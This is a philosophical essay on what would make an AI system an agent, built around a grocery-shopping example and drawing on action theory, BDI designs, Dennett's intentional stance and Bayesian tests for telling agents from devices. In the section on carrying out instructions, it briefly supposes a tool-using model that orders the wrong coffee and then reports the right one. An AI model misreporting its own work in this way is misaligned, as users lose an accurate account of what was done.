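# What It Would Take for an AI System to Be an Agent: Goals, Bodies and Instructions Carried Out in the World

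## What is an agent, and why might producing the right text not be enough?

An agent is something that acts. Philosophers have mostly used the word for people and higher animals, and many of them explain action by beliefs, desires and intentions. Computer scientists use it far more widely, for almost any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to change them. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) notes that most philosophers saw no serious connection between the two usages until the arrival of large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text and the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. In May 2026 IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, held a symposium on whether the two fields mean the same thing by "agency". The report on that meeting, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), describes a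 genuine tension between them.

Suppose someone types "get milk, eggs and coffee" to three systems. A chatbot replies with a shopping plan that includes quantities, a sensible order for walking round the shop and a reminder to check the eggs for cracks. A tool-using language model, meaning one connected to other software, opens a shop's website, fills a basket and pays. A robot goes to the shop and comes back with a bag.

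All three might begin with the same sentence, "I'll get milk, eggs and coffee", and it might be a good sentence in each case, but only the robot's owner has milk in the kitchen an hour later. The chatbot may still have done something, since the user may read the plan and go shopping because of it. Someone who phones the shop and dictates an order has surely acted, even though they only produced words. So one could draw the line between acting and not acting between the chatbot and the model that places the order, or between software and robots. One could also hold that all three act, or that none does.

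### Actions and events

Philosophers of action commonly begin by distinguishing what people do from what merely happens to them, a contrast set out in an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example that reaching for a bicycle is an action, while being pushed towards it by the wind is something that happens to a person.

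The movement alone does not show which of the two has occurred. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, compare a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to anchor on a reef, with a grain of sand tossed about by a current. The two may trace similar paths, but the explanations differ because only the larva uses outside information and its own energy to get something done. Similarly, two identical shopping lists could come from very different processes, and the text alone would not show which process produced each list.

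Many philosophers think the difference is intention. The standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls it, goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. It holds that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose someone intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar by doing so. Alerting the burglar is still something they did, because on this view it is the same event as turning on the light, under a different description. Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, which is typically a goal and a belief about how to reach it. The standard theory adds that the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions must cause the action in the right way.

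When the tool-using model orders the groceries, a server logs a request, a warehouse prints a slip and a bank balance falls. On the standard conception, these events are the model's doing only if it brought them about intentionally under some description, such as "ordering milk". A critic can reply that this requirement is too strict. According to the same encyclopedia entry, some organisms seem capable of genuine agency without having mental representations, and one way to include them is to treat intentional agency as one kind among several. If the requirement is loosened far enough, though, agency is everywhere, because in the broadest sense of the word any two things that affect each other are acting on each other.

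### The textbook definition and the thermostat

Computer scientists sidestep intention and start from a loop. The system senses something, selects a response and carries it out; the response changes the surroundings, and the change shows up in what the system senses next. In Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from the standard textbook of the field, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, which are the parts that produce effects. Everything the agent has perceived so far is its percept sequence. Its behaviour is then a function

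*f* : *P*\* → *A*

where *P*\* is the set of possible percept sequences and *A* the set of available actions. A rule that selects outputs in this way also goes by the name of a policy. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and one simple rule covers every case: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square.

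The definition is useful to engineers because it leaves open what happens inside the system and what it is made of. It also covers a thermostat, which registers the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and then registers the result. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth call the thermostat an agent and add that it has preferences embedded in it, such as a pleasant room, though it arguably does not know them. Even a pocket calculator fits, since one can describe it as perceiving "2 + 2 =" and choosing to display "4". Russell and Norvig raise the calculator case and answer that the notion of an agent is meant as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

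That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means the definition cannot settle the grocery dispute. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, slides adapted from Russell and Norvig's book, gives the example of an "Internet shopping agent" whose actuators include following links, filling in forms and displaying things to the user. If putting text on a screen counts as acting, the chatbot is an agent, as are the other two systems. The table describes all three in these terms.

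| | Chatbot | Tool-using language model | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes in | The user's messages | Messages, web pages, stock lists, confirmations | Messages, camera images, readings from joints and grippers |
| What goes out | Text on a screen | Text that other software runs as searches, clicks and payments | Movements |
| What changes if all goes well | The user knows what to buy | The shop has a paid order | The food is in the kitchen |
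| What can reveal a failure | Only the user's next message | An error message or an "out of stock" notice | A carton that slips, an empty shelf |

Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if receiving any input counts as sensing and producing any output counts as acting, every computer program is an agent. Under their stricter definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not meet this definition, because the payslips it prints do not normally alter its next input and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone runs it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects words as a person types might pass. Franklin and Graesser concede that a thermostat still qualifies.

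It is unclear whether the chatbot counts as an agent under their test. One that prints a shopping plan and stops looks much like the payroll program. But if the user replies that nobody in the house drinks coffee, the plan has affected what the chatbot receives next. In practice, AI researchers also use "agent" more narrowly than their textbooks do. Chai and Railton say that programs that recognise handwritten digits or sort photographs do not usually count as agents because they only predict and categorise, although a label is an output like any other.

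### How a language model produces text, and what a tool loop adds

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. Barandiaran and Almendros describe this process in GPT-3, a model from 2020 whose basic design its successors largely share. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers that represents its relation to other tokens, so that "cat" is close to "tiger" in many respects but far from it in size. Ninety-six successive blocks of calculation then transform these lists according to how the tokens in the text relate to one another. The result is a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The program converts the highest scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a token that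 marks the end. Given "Elephants don't play", the likely continuation is "chess", as in the title of a well-known robotics paper. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers used in these calculations. The network predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of human writing, and after each error an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Further training favours replies that people rated highly. The parameters are then fixed, so a conversation doesn't change the network, and only the text so far carries over from one token to the next.

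A tool-using language model is the same kind of network with a program around it. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether persons must be sentient, calls this program scaffolding that supports sustained reasoning, planning, memory and the use of tools. In the grocery case, the program might list the available tools in the model's input, and the model might then produce a line of text in an agreed format, such as a search for eggs. The program recognises the format, sends the search to the shop's website and pastes the answer into the model's input, and the model runs again. If the eggs have sold out, the next line may be a search for another brand. This continues until the model produces an ordinary message to the user, perhaps that the order will arrive at six. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories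 and relies on notes and photographs.

The network still produces tokens, as it did in the chatbot. A line of text becomes a purchase because a program runs it and a shop accepts the order. One could conclude that the model never does more than write, or that we should assess the model, program and tools together.

The loop also makes mistakes more serious. A chatbot's user can ignore a silly suggestion, but without a person to step in, an error carries over into the next step. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine a recipe carried out with 98% accuracy in which the cake mixture contains eggshells and goes into the fridge instead of the oven. If each step of a twenty-step task independently succeeds 98% of the time and nothing repairs a failure, the whole task succeeds only about two times in three. Feedback from the environment can help the system recover from some failures, such as when the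 shop's website reports that the eggs have sold out.

### Embodied, situated and grounded

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, distinguished between situated and embodied systems, two terms that are often confused in this debate. A situated system deals with the here and now of an environment that directly influences its behaviour. An embodied system has a physical body, and its actions immediately affect its own sensations. An airline reservation system is situated but not embodied. It handles thousands of requests a second and its answers vary as its database changes, but it interacts with the world only through messages. An industrial spray-painting robot of the time was embodied but not situated. It had a physical arm and corrected for gravity, but it followed its programmed motions without perceiving the shape of the object in front of it.

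By this division, the tool-using model is situated when it works with the shop's live stock list, but it has no body. A robot that fetches groceries needs to be both situated and embodied, since a body that only repeated yesterday's movements could close its gripper on an empty shelf. Brooks thought that AI research should build on mobile robots. Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could study complete agents just as well, and at less expense, in real software environments such as operating systems and databases. Russell and Norvig similarly hold that whether an environment is "real" or "artificial" matters much less than how complicated the relation is between what the system does, what it perceives and how well it succeeds.

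Grounding is the connection between words or internal states and the things they are about. A thermostat has a body and a live connection to its room, but it has no words to ground. The chatbot has plenty of words, but Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it can organise tokens about mothers, mice or forests only through the traces people have left in texts. Having a body does not automatically settle whether reading a stock list, or using a camera and a gripper, is enough to connect "eggs" with eggs.

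### What agency might require

Five requirements recur when people try to say what the thermostat lacks, or what the robot has and the chatbot does not.

On the most traditional account, an agent is something that acts for reasons. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. He argues that having mechanical parts doesn't rule this out, because humans are also made of individually mindless cells. *AI Narrative Breakdown (2026)* requires considerably more, including an intention of one's own and a moment of conscious decision. It argues that AI systems have no meaningful agency because their purposes come from outside.

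That complaint is really about a second requirement, having goals, which roughly means tending towards some outcome and correcting course on the way. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre likewise held that agents pursue their own goals, whereas people assign AI systems theirs. Jeff Sebo, on the same panel, warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans too.

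Being an agent may also require learning from the effects of one's own behaviour. Russell and Norvig describe a sphex wasp that drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If someone moves the caterpillar a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp goes back to the dragging stage, and it will repeat this dozens of times without changing its plan. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accordingly want an agent's behaviour to depend on what that individual has learned and achieved over time.

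Others think an agent needs a body, or even a life to sustain. Barandiaran and Almendros require an autonomous agent to be a product of its own activity and to generate its own norms, as living things do. They acknowledge that language models fit comfortably within a rival view, which treats the mind as information processing over representations of the world. Participants at the symposium debated embodiment repeatedly and reached no consensus.

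The last requirement is that the system's words be grounded, so that "milk" refers to actual milk in the request, the order and the robot's instructions.

A system may meet some of these requirements and not others, and some writers doubt that a single line separates agents from everything else. Sebo distinguishes minimal agency, which requires goal-directed behaviour and some adaptive autonomy, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds reflection on those beliefs and desires. Chai and Railton prefer a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to some degree. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil still want a threshold, because people trust agents but only rely on machines that resemble them. The household with no milk, for example, might hand its bank card to a system it trusted, but set a spending limit on the card if it only relied on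 the system.

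## What is it to carry out an instruction rather than describe doing so?

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains an example that bears directly on the three grocery systems. A man goes round town buying things from a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists are the same. But if the shopper's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the word on his list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the notebook, and changing the word corrects it.

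Anscombe holds that a shopping list bears the same relation to the shopper's basket whether he wrote it himself or got it from his wife, though his own list would express an intention and hers would have the role of an order. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost, 2012) quotes the passage at length. Philosophers now call this relation direction of fit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that to correct a mismatch, the detective amends his list, while the shopper amends the contents of his basket. A report has to match the world, whereas an order or an intention requires someone to make the world match it.

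The wording of a sentence does not determine its direction of fit. "I'll get milk, eggs and coffee" could predict what the speaker will do or express an intention to do it. Anscombe's test is to ask "Why?". If the speaker gives a reason for doing it ("we've run out"), the sentence expresses an intention. If the speaker gives evidence that it will happen ("I always end up doing the shopping"), the sentence is closer to a forecast.

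Carrying out an instruction also requires more than the right result. If a neighbour happens to drop off milk, eggs and coffee, the household has what it wanted, but nobody has carried out the request. Whoever received the instruction has to bring about the result, and do so because of the instruction.

The chatbot's shopping plan can be good or bad, and it may contain false statements about where shops keep the eggs. But the chatbot doesn't fill a basket, so it can't put the wrong item in one. If the user follows the plan and picks up decaffeinated coffee by accident, the mistake is the user's. If the chatbot writes "Done, your order is on its way", it makes the same kind of mistake as the detective, a false report.

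The tool-using model fills a basket on the shop's server, as the shopper does, and writes a closing message to the user, which is a record like the detective's. It might order decaffeinated coffee by mistake and then report that it ordered the ordinary kind. Changing the message to "I ordered decaf" would correct the record but leave the wrong coffee in the order. Checking whether the model carried out the request requires looking at the order itself, because the message can be wrong independently. The robot's bag needs checking for the same reason, since it may contain cracked eggs whatever its log records.

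Still, when a vending machine drops the wrong chocolate bar, the result also doesn't match the request, and most people would call that a fault in the machine. Frost says that things without minds, such as rocks and pistons, don't make mistakes at all. The standard that makes the basket wrong may come entirely from the user. This instruction can't be carried out without a basket, but having one doesn't settle whether the system carried out the instruction or was only the means by which the user did.

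Many philosophers have tried to extend direction of fit to states of mind, saying that beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit desires. Frost argues that the two cases are not really symmetrical. A false belief is defective and should be given up, but there is no matching sense in which the world ought to change to satisfy a desire to murder someone out of curiosity. Michael Smith avoided the "ought" by describing what the two states tend to do. When someone perceives that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and dispose the person to bring it about.

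Smith's version would be convenient for machines because an engineer could check it. When the shop reports that the eggs have sold out, the engineer could see whether the system only changes its record of the stock or also looks for eggs elsewhere. But Frost has counterexamples for both belief and desire. Trust in a friend's innocence can survive appearances to the contrary, and the desire that a car be red right now may fade when one sees that it isn't. Frost reads Anscombe as comparing a belief with an event, a performance, which goes wrong by failing. That reading suits the grocery case better, since the household cares more about whether the shopping failed than about whether the system contained a particular kind of state.

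### Acting for a reason

A vending machine and a shopper can both deliver the wrong thing, but the shopper normally has a reason for what he does. Donald Davidson set out the most influential account of this in a 1963 paper, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A person who acts for a reason has what he calls a pro attitude towards actions of some kind, which may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The shopper reaches for the coffee because he wants to buy what is on the list and believes that coffee is on it. Davidson calls the pair a primary reason and lays down a condition for it:

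An agent's primary reason for performing an action under a given description must consist of a pro attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that the action, under that description, has that property.

In the burglar example, how the action is described matters because wanting to light the room is a reason for turning on the light but not for alerting the burglar.

The belief and the desire justify the action only in the sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. Davidson also claimed, more controversially, that they cause it. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything, and Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. He argued that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not because of that reason. For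 example, a shopper who loves coffee might buy it every week without looking at his list. The list gives him a reason to buy coffee, but he doesn't buy it because it is on the list. Davidson held that those who deny that reasons are causes must explain this difference in some other way, and that talk of "patterns" or "contexts" does not explain it.

This fits the earlier point about the neighbour. To carry out an instruction, it isn't enough to behave in a way that happens to match it; the instruction must be part of the reason that produced the behaviour.

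The theory has a problem, because a belief and a desire can cause what they justify without producing an intentional action. Davidson discusses two such cases in his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act". In the first, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted to kill his victim, and his attempt did kill him, but it is doubtful that he killed him intentionally. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed repairing the theory by requiring that events unfold roughly as the agent's practical reasoning had them unfolding. The man's reasoning had the bullet wounding and killing his victim, and did not include a stampede.

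Davidson was unsure whether that repair worked, but he thought a related problem was insurmountable. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. Here the deviation happens inside the climber, between his attitudes and the movement. If we add that the belief and desire must first make him want to loosen his grip, we still have to explain how they caused that further want and how the want caused his hands to open. Davidson continued to hold that reasons are causes, but he despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation and gave up on a full analysis. He admits in the introduction to the collection that this contradicts an optimistic footnote in the 1963 paper.

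In a software version, suppose the request for milk, eggs and coffee leads the tool-using model to produce a garbled line of text that crashes the program. The shop's website responds to the crash by repeating the household's last order, which happened to be for the same items. The request caused the right delivery and would have justified it, but hardly anyone would say that the model had carried out the instruction. Inspecting the basket would not reveal the problem.

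### Guiding the movement

Harry Frankfurt rejected the causal theory's focus on what happens before a movement and looked at what happens during it. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he asked whether "the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance", a line that *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* quotes. The climber's fingers open, but he is not controlling them as they open. If he had been letting the rope out on purpose, he could have gripped harder when it began to run too fast.

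Carter explains that Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. Purposive behaviour is not always action. A pupil moves purposively when it widens as the light fades, but this is not an action because the person does not guide it. Guidance need not involve effort. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and touch nothing, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready to brake or steer when he needs to. Guidance doesn't require sophisticated reasons either. In an example from Frankfurt that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs.

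A robot hand that tightens when a milk carton starts to slip makes the sort of adjustment Frankfurt describes. The tool-using model can't change a purchase request after sending it, but it can respond between steps, for instance by searching for another brand of eggs. The chatbot can adjust its text as it writes, because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the plan is on the screen, it can guide the shopping only if the user comes back with a question.

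Frankfurt's account leaves open whether these adjustments are more like the spider's steps or the widening pupil. He takes it for granted that an agent is doing the guiding. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong separates two questions. The familiar "problem of action" is how to tell what a system does from what merely happens to it. The "problem of agenthood" is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers could mostly ignore the second problem because they were discussing healthy adult humans, but Wong argues that for AI it has to come first. If Wong is right, Frankfurt has given a good way to sort an agent's movements, but we can't simply use it to find out whether something is an agent.

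Even in people, guiding a movement may not be enough to make it an action. *Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie* argues that an action also needs a reason that starts it and an aim that directs it, while guidance carries it out. This seems right for instructions. A shop-cleaning robot may steer round the dairy aisle with perfect control, and even push a carton of milk towards the exit, without carrying out anyone's request for milk. A defender of Davidson can also adopt Frankfurt's insight by requiring that an intention go on controlling the movement until it is finished. That would deal with the case of the climber, whose thought set off the movement but did not control it afterwards.

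### Plans, and software that makes them

Unlike letting go of a rope, shopping takes a morning and may need arranging days ahead. Davidson's 1963 paper did little to explain such planning. He had assumed that he could explain intending to do something later in terms of acting with an intention now. He changed his mind when he considered pure intending, in which there is no action for the intention to belong to. For example, someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a hammer. He came to think that intending was the basic notion and the hardest of the three that Anscombe had distinguished, the others being acting intentionally and acting with an intention.

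Michael Bratman built a theory around such intentions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). For him, an intention is typically part of a larger plan, and it settles what to do in a way that a desire does not. Someone can rationally want both to go shopping on Saturday morning and to stay in bed. Once they decide on Tuesday to go shopping, they normally stop weighing the question, turn down invitations that would clash, and start working out how to get to the shop. They can still change their mind if the shop burns down. Deciding in advance is useful to creatures with limited time and attention, because it lets them do some of their thinking early and rely on the result.

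Computer scientists face the same problem of limited time, and some adopted Bratman's solution. The resulting belief-desire-intention (BDI) design became popular in the 1990s. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues described it as possibly the best known and best studied model of practical reasoning agents. The main example in *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) is air-traffic management. A program has to estimate when each aircraft will arrive, choose a good landing order and issue directives to pilots. The wind can change while the program is still calculating, and each wind reading covers only some places.

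Rao and Georgeff derive the three components from these demands. The program's beliefs are its information about the current situation, which it updates after each observation. Its desires are the objectives it could pursue and their priorities, and these may conflict, as when two aircraft can't both land at the best time. Its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. Rao and Georgeff have the program store its intentions and limit how often it reconsiders them, because choosing afresh after every change, as classical decision theory prescribes, could use up all the time available for acting. The program still has to reconsider sometimes, or it would do what an ordinary program does and run its chosen procedure to the end even if the wind had made that procedure useless.

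In outline, the program repeats the following cycle:

1. Take in new events and update the beliefs.
2. Find the options that fit the present situation, usually from a library of plans that programmers have written in advance.
3. Choose among them and add the choice to the intentions.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention.
5. Drop any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.

The designer decides how readily the program drops an intention. Suppose a BDI grocery program intends to order eggs from a particular shop. If it is blindly committed, it rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with the intention, so a notice that the shop has stopped selling eggs makes no difference. A single-minded program accepts the notice and gives up the order. But if the user decides she doesn't want eggs, the single-minded program still orders them, because only changes in its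 beliefs can make it drop an intention. In an open-minded program, changes in desires can do so too. The household would presumably want the open-minded version, since someone who carries out a request should normally stop when the person who made it withdraws it.

Rao and Georgeff also expressed the design in a formal logic, in which each possible world is a branching tree of futures and an intention picks out the best branches. This logic was too demanding to run, and Rao (1996) acknowledged that working systems had tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures instead. An intention in such a system might be an entry in a list, and the program executes the next step when it reaches that entry.

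This is close to a mechanical version of Davidson's picture, because the stored objective and the stored information together cause the behaviour they justify. An obvious objection is that the program seems to have beliefs and desires only because of how its parts are labelled. If a programmer renamed the "desires" file "table 2", the program would run the same way, but fewer people would be inclined to say it wanted anything. A defender can answer that renaming a part of the brain would change nothing either, and that a component's role matters rather than its name. Daniel Dennett is more permissive, and would count a system as a believer if treating it as one reliably predicts its behaviour. For a language model, the dispute begins with whether any component plays these roles at all, since its designers did not set aside a place in the network for beliefs or desires and it is unclear whether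 training has produced anything equivalent.

### When speaking is acting

People do many things just by speaking, so the chatbot's lack of a shopping basket may matter less than it has seemed so far. As the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s, someone who says "I promise to be there" in the right circumstances is making a promise, not describing one. Orders, bets and apologies work similarly. In Anscombe's example, the wife gave an order by handing over a list. Davidson's theory also allows for such cases. He observes that a person may conceive of an action as a lie or an insult, and that we understand it by seeing its place among rules and conventions.

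The way people talk to chatbots is fairly weak evidence that a chatbot acts whenever it replies. Wong notes that one could argue that conversations with systems such as ChatGPT presuppose communicative agency on the system's part. Users ask these systems questions, object to the answers and sometimes apologise. But drivers also follow a satnav's recorded directions, and few of them suppose that the device has given them an order.

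A promise gives the speaker something to do, whereas an order gives the hearer something to do. So if the chatbot's "I'll get milk, eggs and coffee" were a promise, an empty kitchen on Saturday would be the chatbot's own failure. But the words alone don't make a promise. An actor who says "I promise" on stage hasn't promised the audience anything, and a printer that prints the sentence from a file hasn't promised anything either.

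One thing missing in the printer's case is any intention to communicate. A person who makes a promise normally intends the listener to take it as a promise, and to do so by recognising that intention. To do the same, a chatbot would need to represent its listener in some way and choose its words for their effect on what the listener will understand. Producing a sentence because it is a likely continuation of the text wouldn't be enough by itself, although that description might leave out much of what happens in the network.

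A promise also has to bear on what the speaker does later. Intentions, as Bratman describes them, are well suited to this, because an intention formed on Tuesday to do something on Saturday lasts until then and rules out conflicting options. A tool-using model that has stored a task for Saturday has something that could play this part, but a chatbot whose conversation has closed, and which has no memory outside it, does not. Still, the intention can't be strictly necessary, because a liar who promises to pay on Friday without intending to has still made a promise. Other people can hold the liar to it, just as they can hold an honest speaker to a promise.

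What counts as carrying out an instruction depends partly on the standing of whoever acts. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes legal agency as the ability of a legal person to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through actions. Having rights is not enough, since children have them but generally lack the competence to enter into contracts. A legal agent need not be human, because corporations own property and make contracts in their own names. Fourie lists individual AI systems as a controversial case and argues that one can consider the case without assuming that they are moral agents.

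When the tool-using model submits an order, its text does change rights and duties, because the account holder now owes the shop money. An employee who signs a contract for a company also binds someone else, and the employee certainly acts in signing. But a rubber stamp with the director's signature can bind the company too, and the stamp doesn't act. The legal effect of the order therefore can't show whether the model is more like the employee or the stamp.

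## When does a system pursue a goal, and how can one tell?

A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, and a robot hand corrects its grip on a slipping carton. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that purpose amounts to correction of this kind. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to let a future event, the goal, cause the behaviour leading up to it. The three answered that present signals can guide the behaviour. A target-seeking torpedo picks up signals from a ship and steers to reduce the gap between its own course and the ship's position. If the ship turns, the gap widens and the torpedo turns as well. Engineers call this negative feedback. A clock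 doesn't pursue a goal in this sense, because its hands aren't heading for any final position, even though people build clocks for a purpose.

The paper also used feedback to explain how purposeful movement fails. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, can't carry a glass of water to their mouths. Much like a machine whose feedback over-corrects, the arm swings too far one way and then too far the other, until the water spills.

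By this standard, the robot pursues a goal when it steers round a trolley towards the milk, and so does the tool-using model when a "sold out" notice leads it to search for another brand. But a system can have a goal without receiving signals from it. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people pursue things that aren't there. Someone who searches the fridge for milk that ran out yesterday is looking for milk, though there is no milk to send a signal. Returning to the same state after a disturbance isn't sufficient for having a goal either. Hardly anyone would say that a marble in a bowl is trying to reach the bottom, though it rolls back there whenever someone pushes it.

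### Ascribing goals in order to predict

For Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal when ascribing that goal to it predicts its behaviour reliably, and better than the available alternatives do. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works it out from physics. From the design stance, one assumes the thing works as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, decides what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats his example that it is more practical to say a chess program "wants" to protect its queen than to trace what happens in the machine.

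Dennett thought the intentional stance picks out a real pattern, which would make goals more than a convenient fiction. In "True Believers" (1981) he imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone, hears that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss for dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human bystander predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian could reach the same prediction only by an enormous calculation, and would find the bystander's success astonishing. The Martian would also miss that the bystander's prediction holds across the many different routes the husband could take home.

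In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett put the point in terms of compression. Data contain a pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. "It is heading for the milk" sums up many possible paths through a shop. Whether those paths have something in common doesn't depend on anyone noticing it.

The usual objection is that this makes goals too easy to attribute. Dennett considered a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, suggest a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. Both descriptions fit the behaviour. Dennett replied that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds no predictions, because anyone who predicts that it will stay put is relying on what they already knew about furniture.

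If that reply is right, the intentional stance should fail for some systems that produce fluent text. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a similar test for beliefs. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case they asked for sixteen outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. From some of these they inferred a single number for how strongly the model believed something about the case, then used it to predict the rest. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but much less often for weaker ones. A system can therefore fail the standard for having beliefs. The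 test provides little evidence about goals, however, because the prompts supplied the objectives.

Another objection is that predicting a system well by attributing goals to it doesn't show that it has them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looked each one up. People could predict its replies from the intentional stance, but Block denied that it was intelligent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise warns that a useful intentional description is not evidence of intentionality. One could answer that Block's table would be too large to build, so any real machine that performed as well would need a more compact internal organisation. But this doesn't show that the organisation would include a goal.

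### Agent or device

Dennett never said exactly how much better a prediction has to be. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned his comparison into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis describes a system by a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" hypothesis describes it by a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes, and assumes that the system mostly chooses outputs that lead to high value. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two families. After watching the system, the probability that it is an agent is

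*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

Here *M*<sub>g</sub> is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent hypotheses assigned to the observed behaviour, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same average for the device hypotheses. In the most general version, shorter descriptions receive more weight. A falling stone is then a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves is purely reactive, but describing it as wanting to win is far simpler than listing its parameters.

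In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under each of the four agent hypotheses, the triangle's goal was a different balloon. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses predicted its moves better than the device hypotheses by a factor of about 940. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. When it turned at each wall, the calculation strongly favoured a device, although an observer might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

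The calculation gave random movement a 92% probability of being a device, even though neither family predicted it well. It only compares the two explanations with each other, so a poor explanation can still get a high probability if the other is worse.

### A robot with a blocked route

The same reasoning applies to the grocery robot. Suppose trolleys block its way six times, and each time it has four directions to choose from. The hypothesis "it wants the milk" gives each move that it actually makes a probability of 0.9. The hypothesis "it runs a fixed route" has nothing to say about detours, so it gives each move a probability of 0.25. Each move therefore favours the goal by 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6, and if the moves are independent, all six favour it by

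3.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2,177 to 1

This is a comparison between two hypotheses, not the probability that the robot wants milk, even though it looks overwhelming. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the goal hypothesis ends up about 99.95% probable. Someone with good reason to start at 10,000 to 1 against it should end at about 18%.

The multiplication also assumes that each detour is independent evidence. If the same trolley blocked the robot six times and the same routine ran each time, the six detours would be only slightly stronger evidence than one detour, which gives only 3.6 to 1.

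A larger difficulty is that "it runs a fixed route" was an easy hypothesis to reject. Another hypothesis is that the robot drives to shelf 14 by whatever way is open and picks up what it finds there. This also gives each move a probability of 0.9, so the six detours are no evidence for or against it compared with the hypothesis that the robot is trying to get the milk. To separate the two, someone would have to move the milk to shelf 20 and let the robot learn that it had moved. If the robot still goes to shelf 14 and comes back with orange juice, it was not trying to get the milk.

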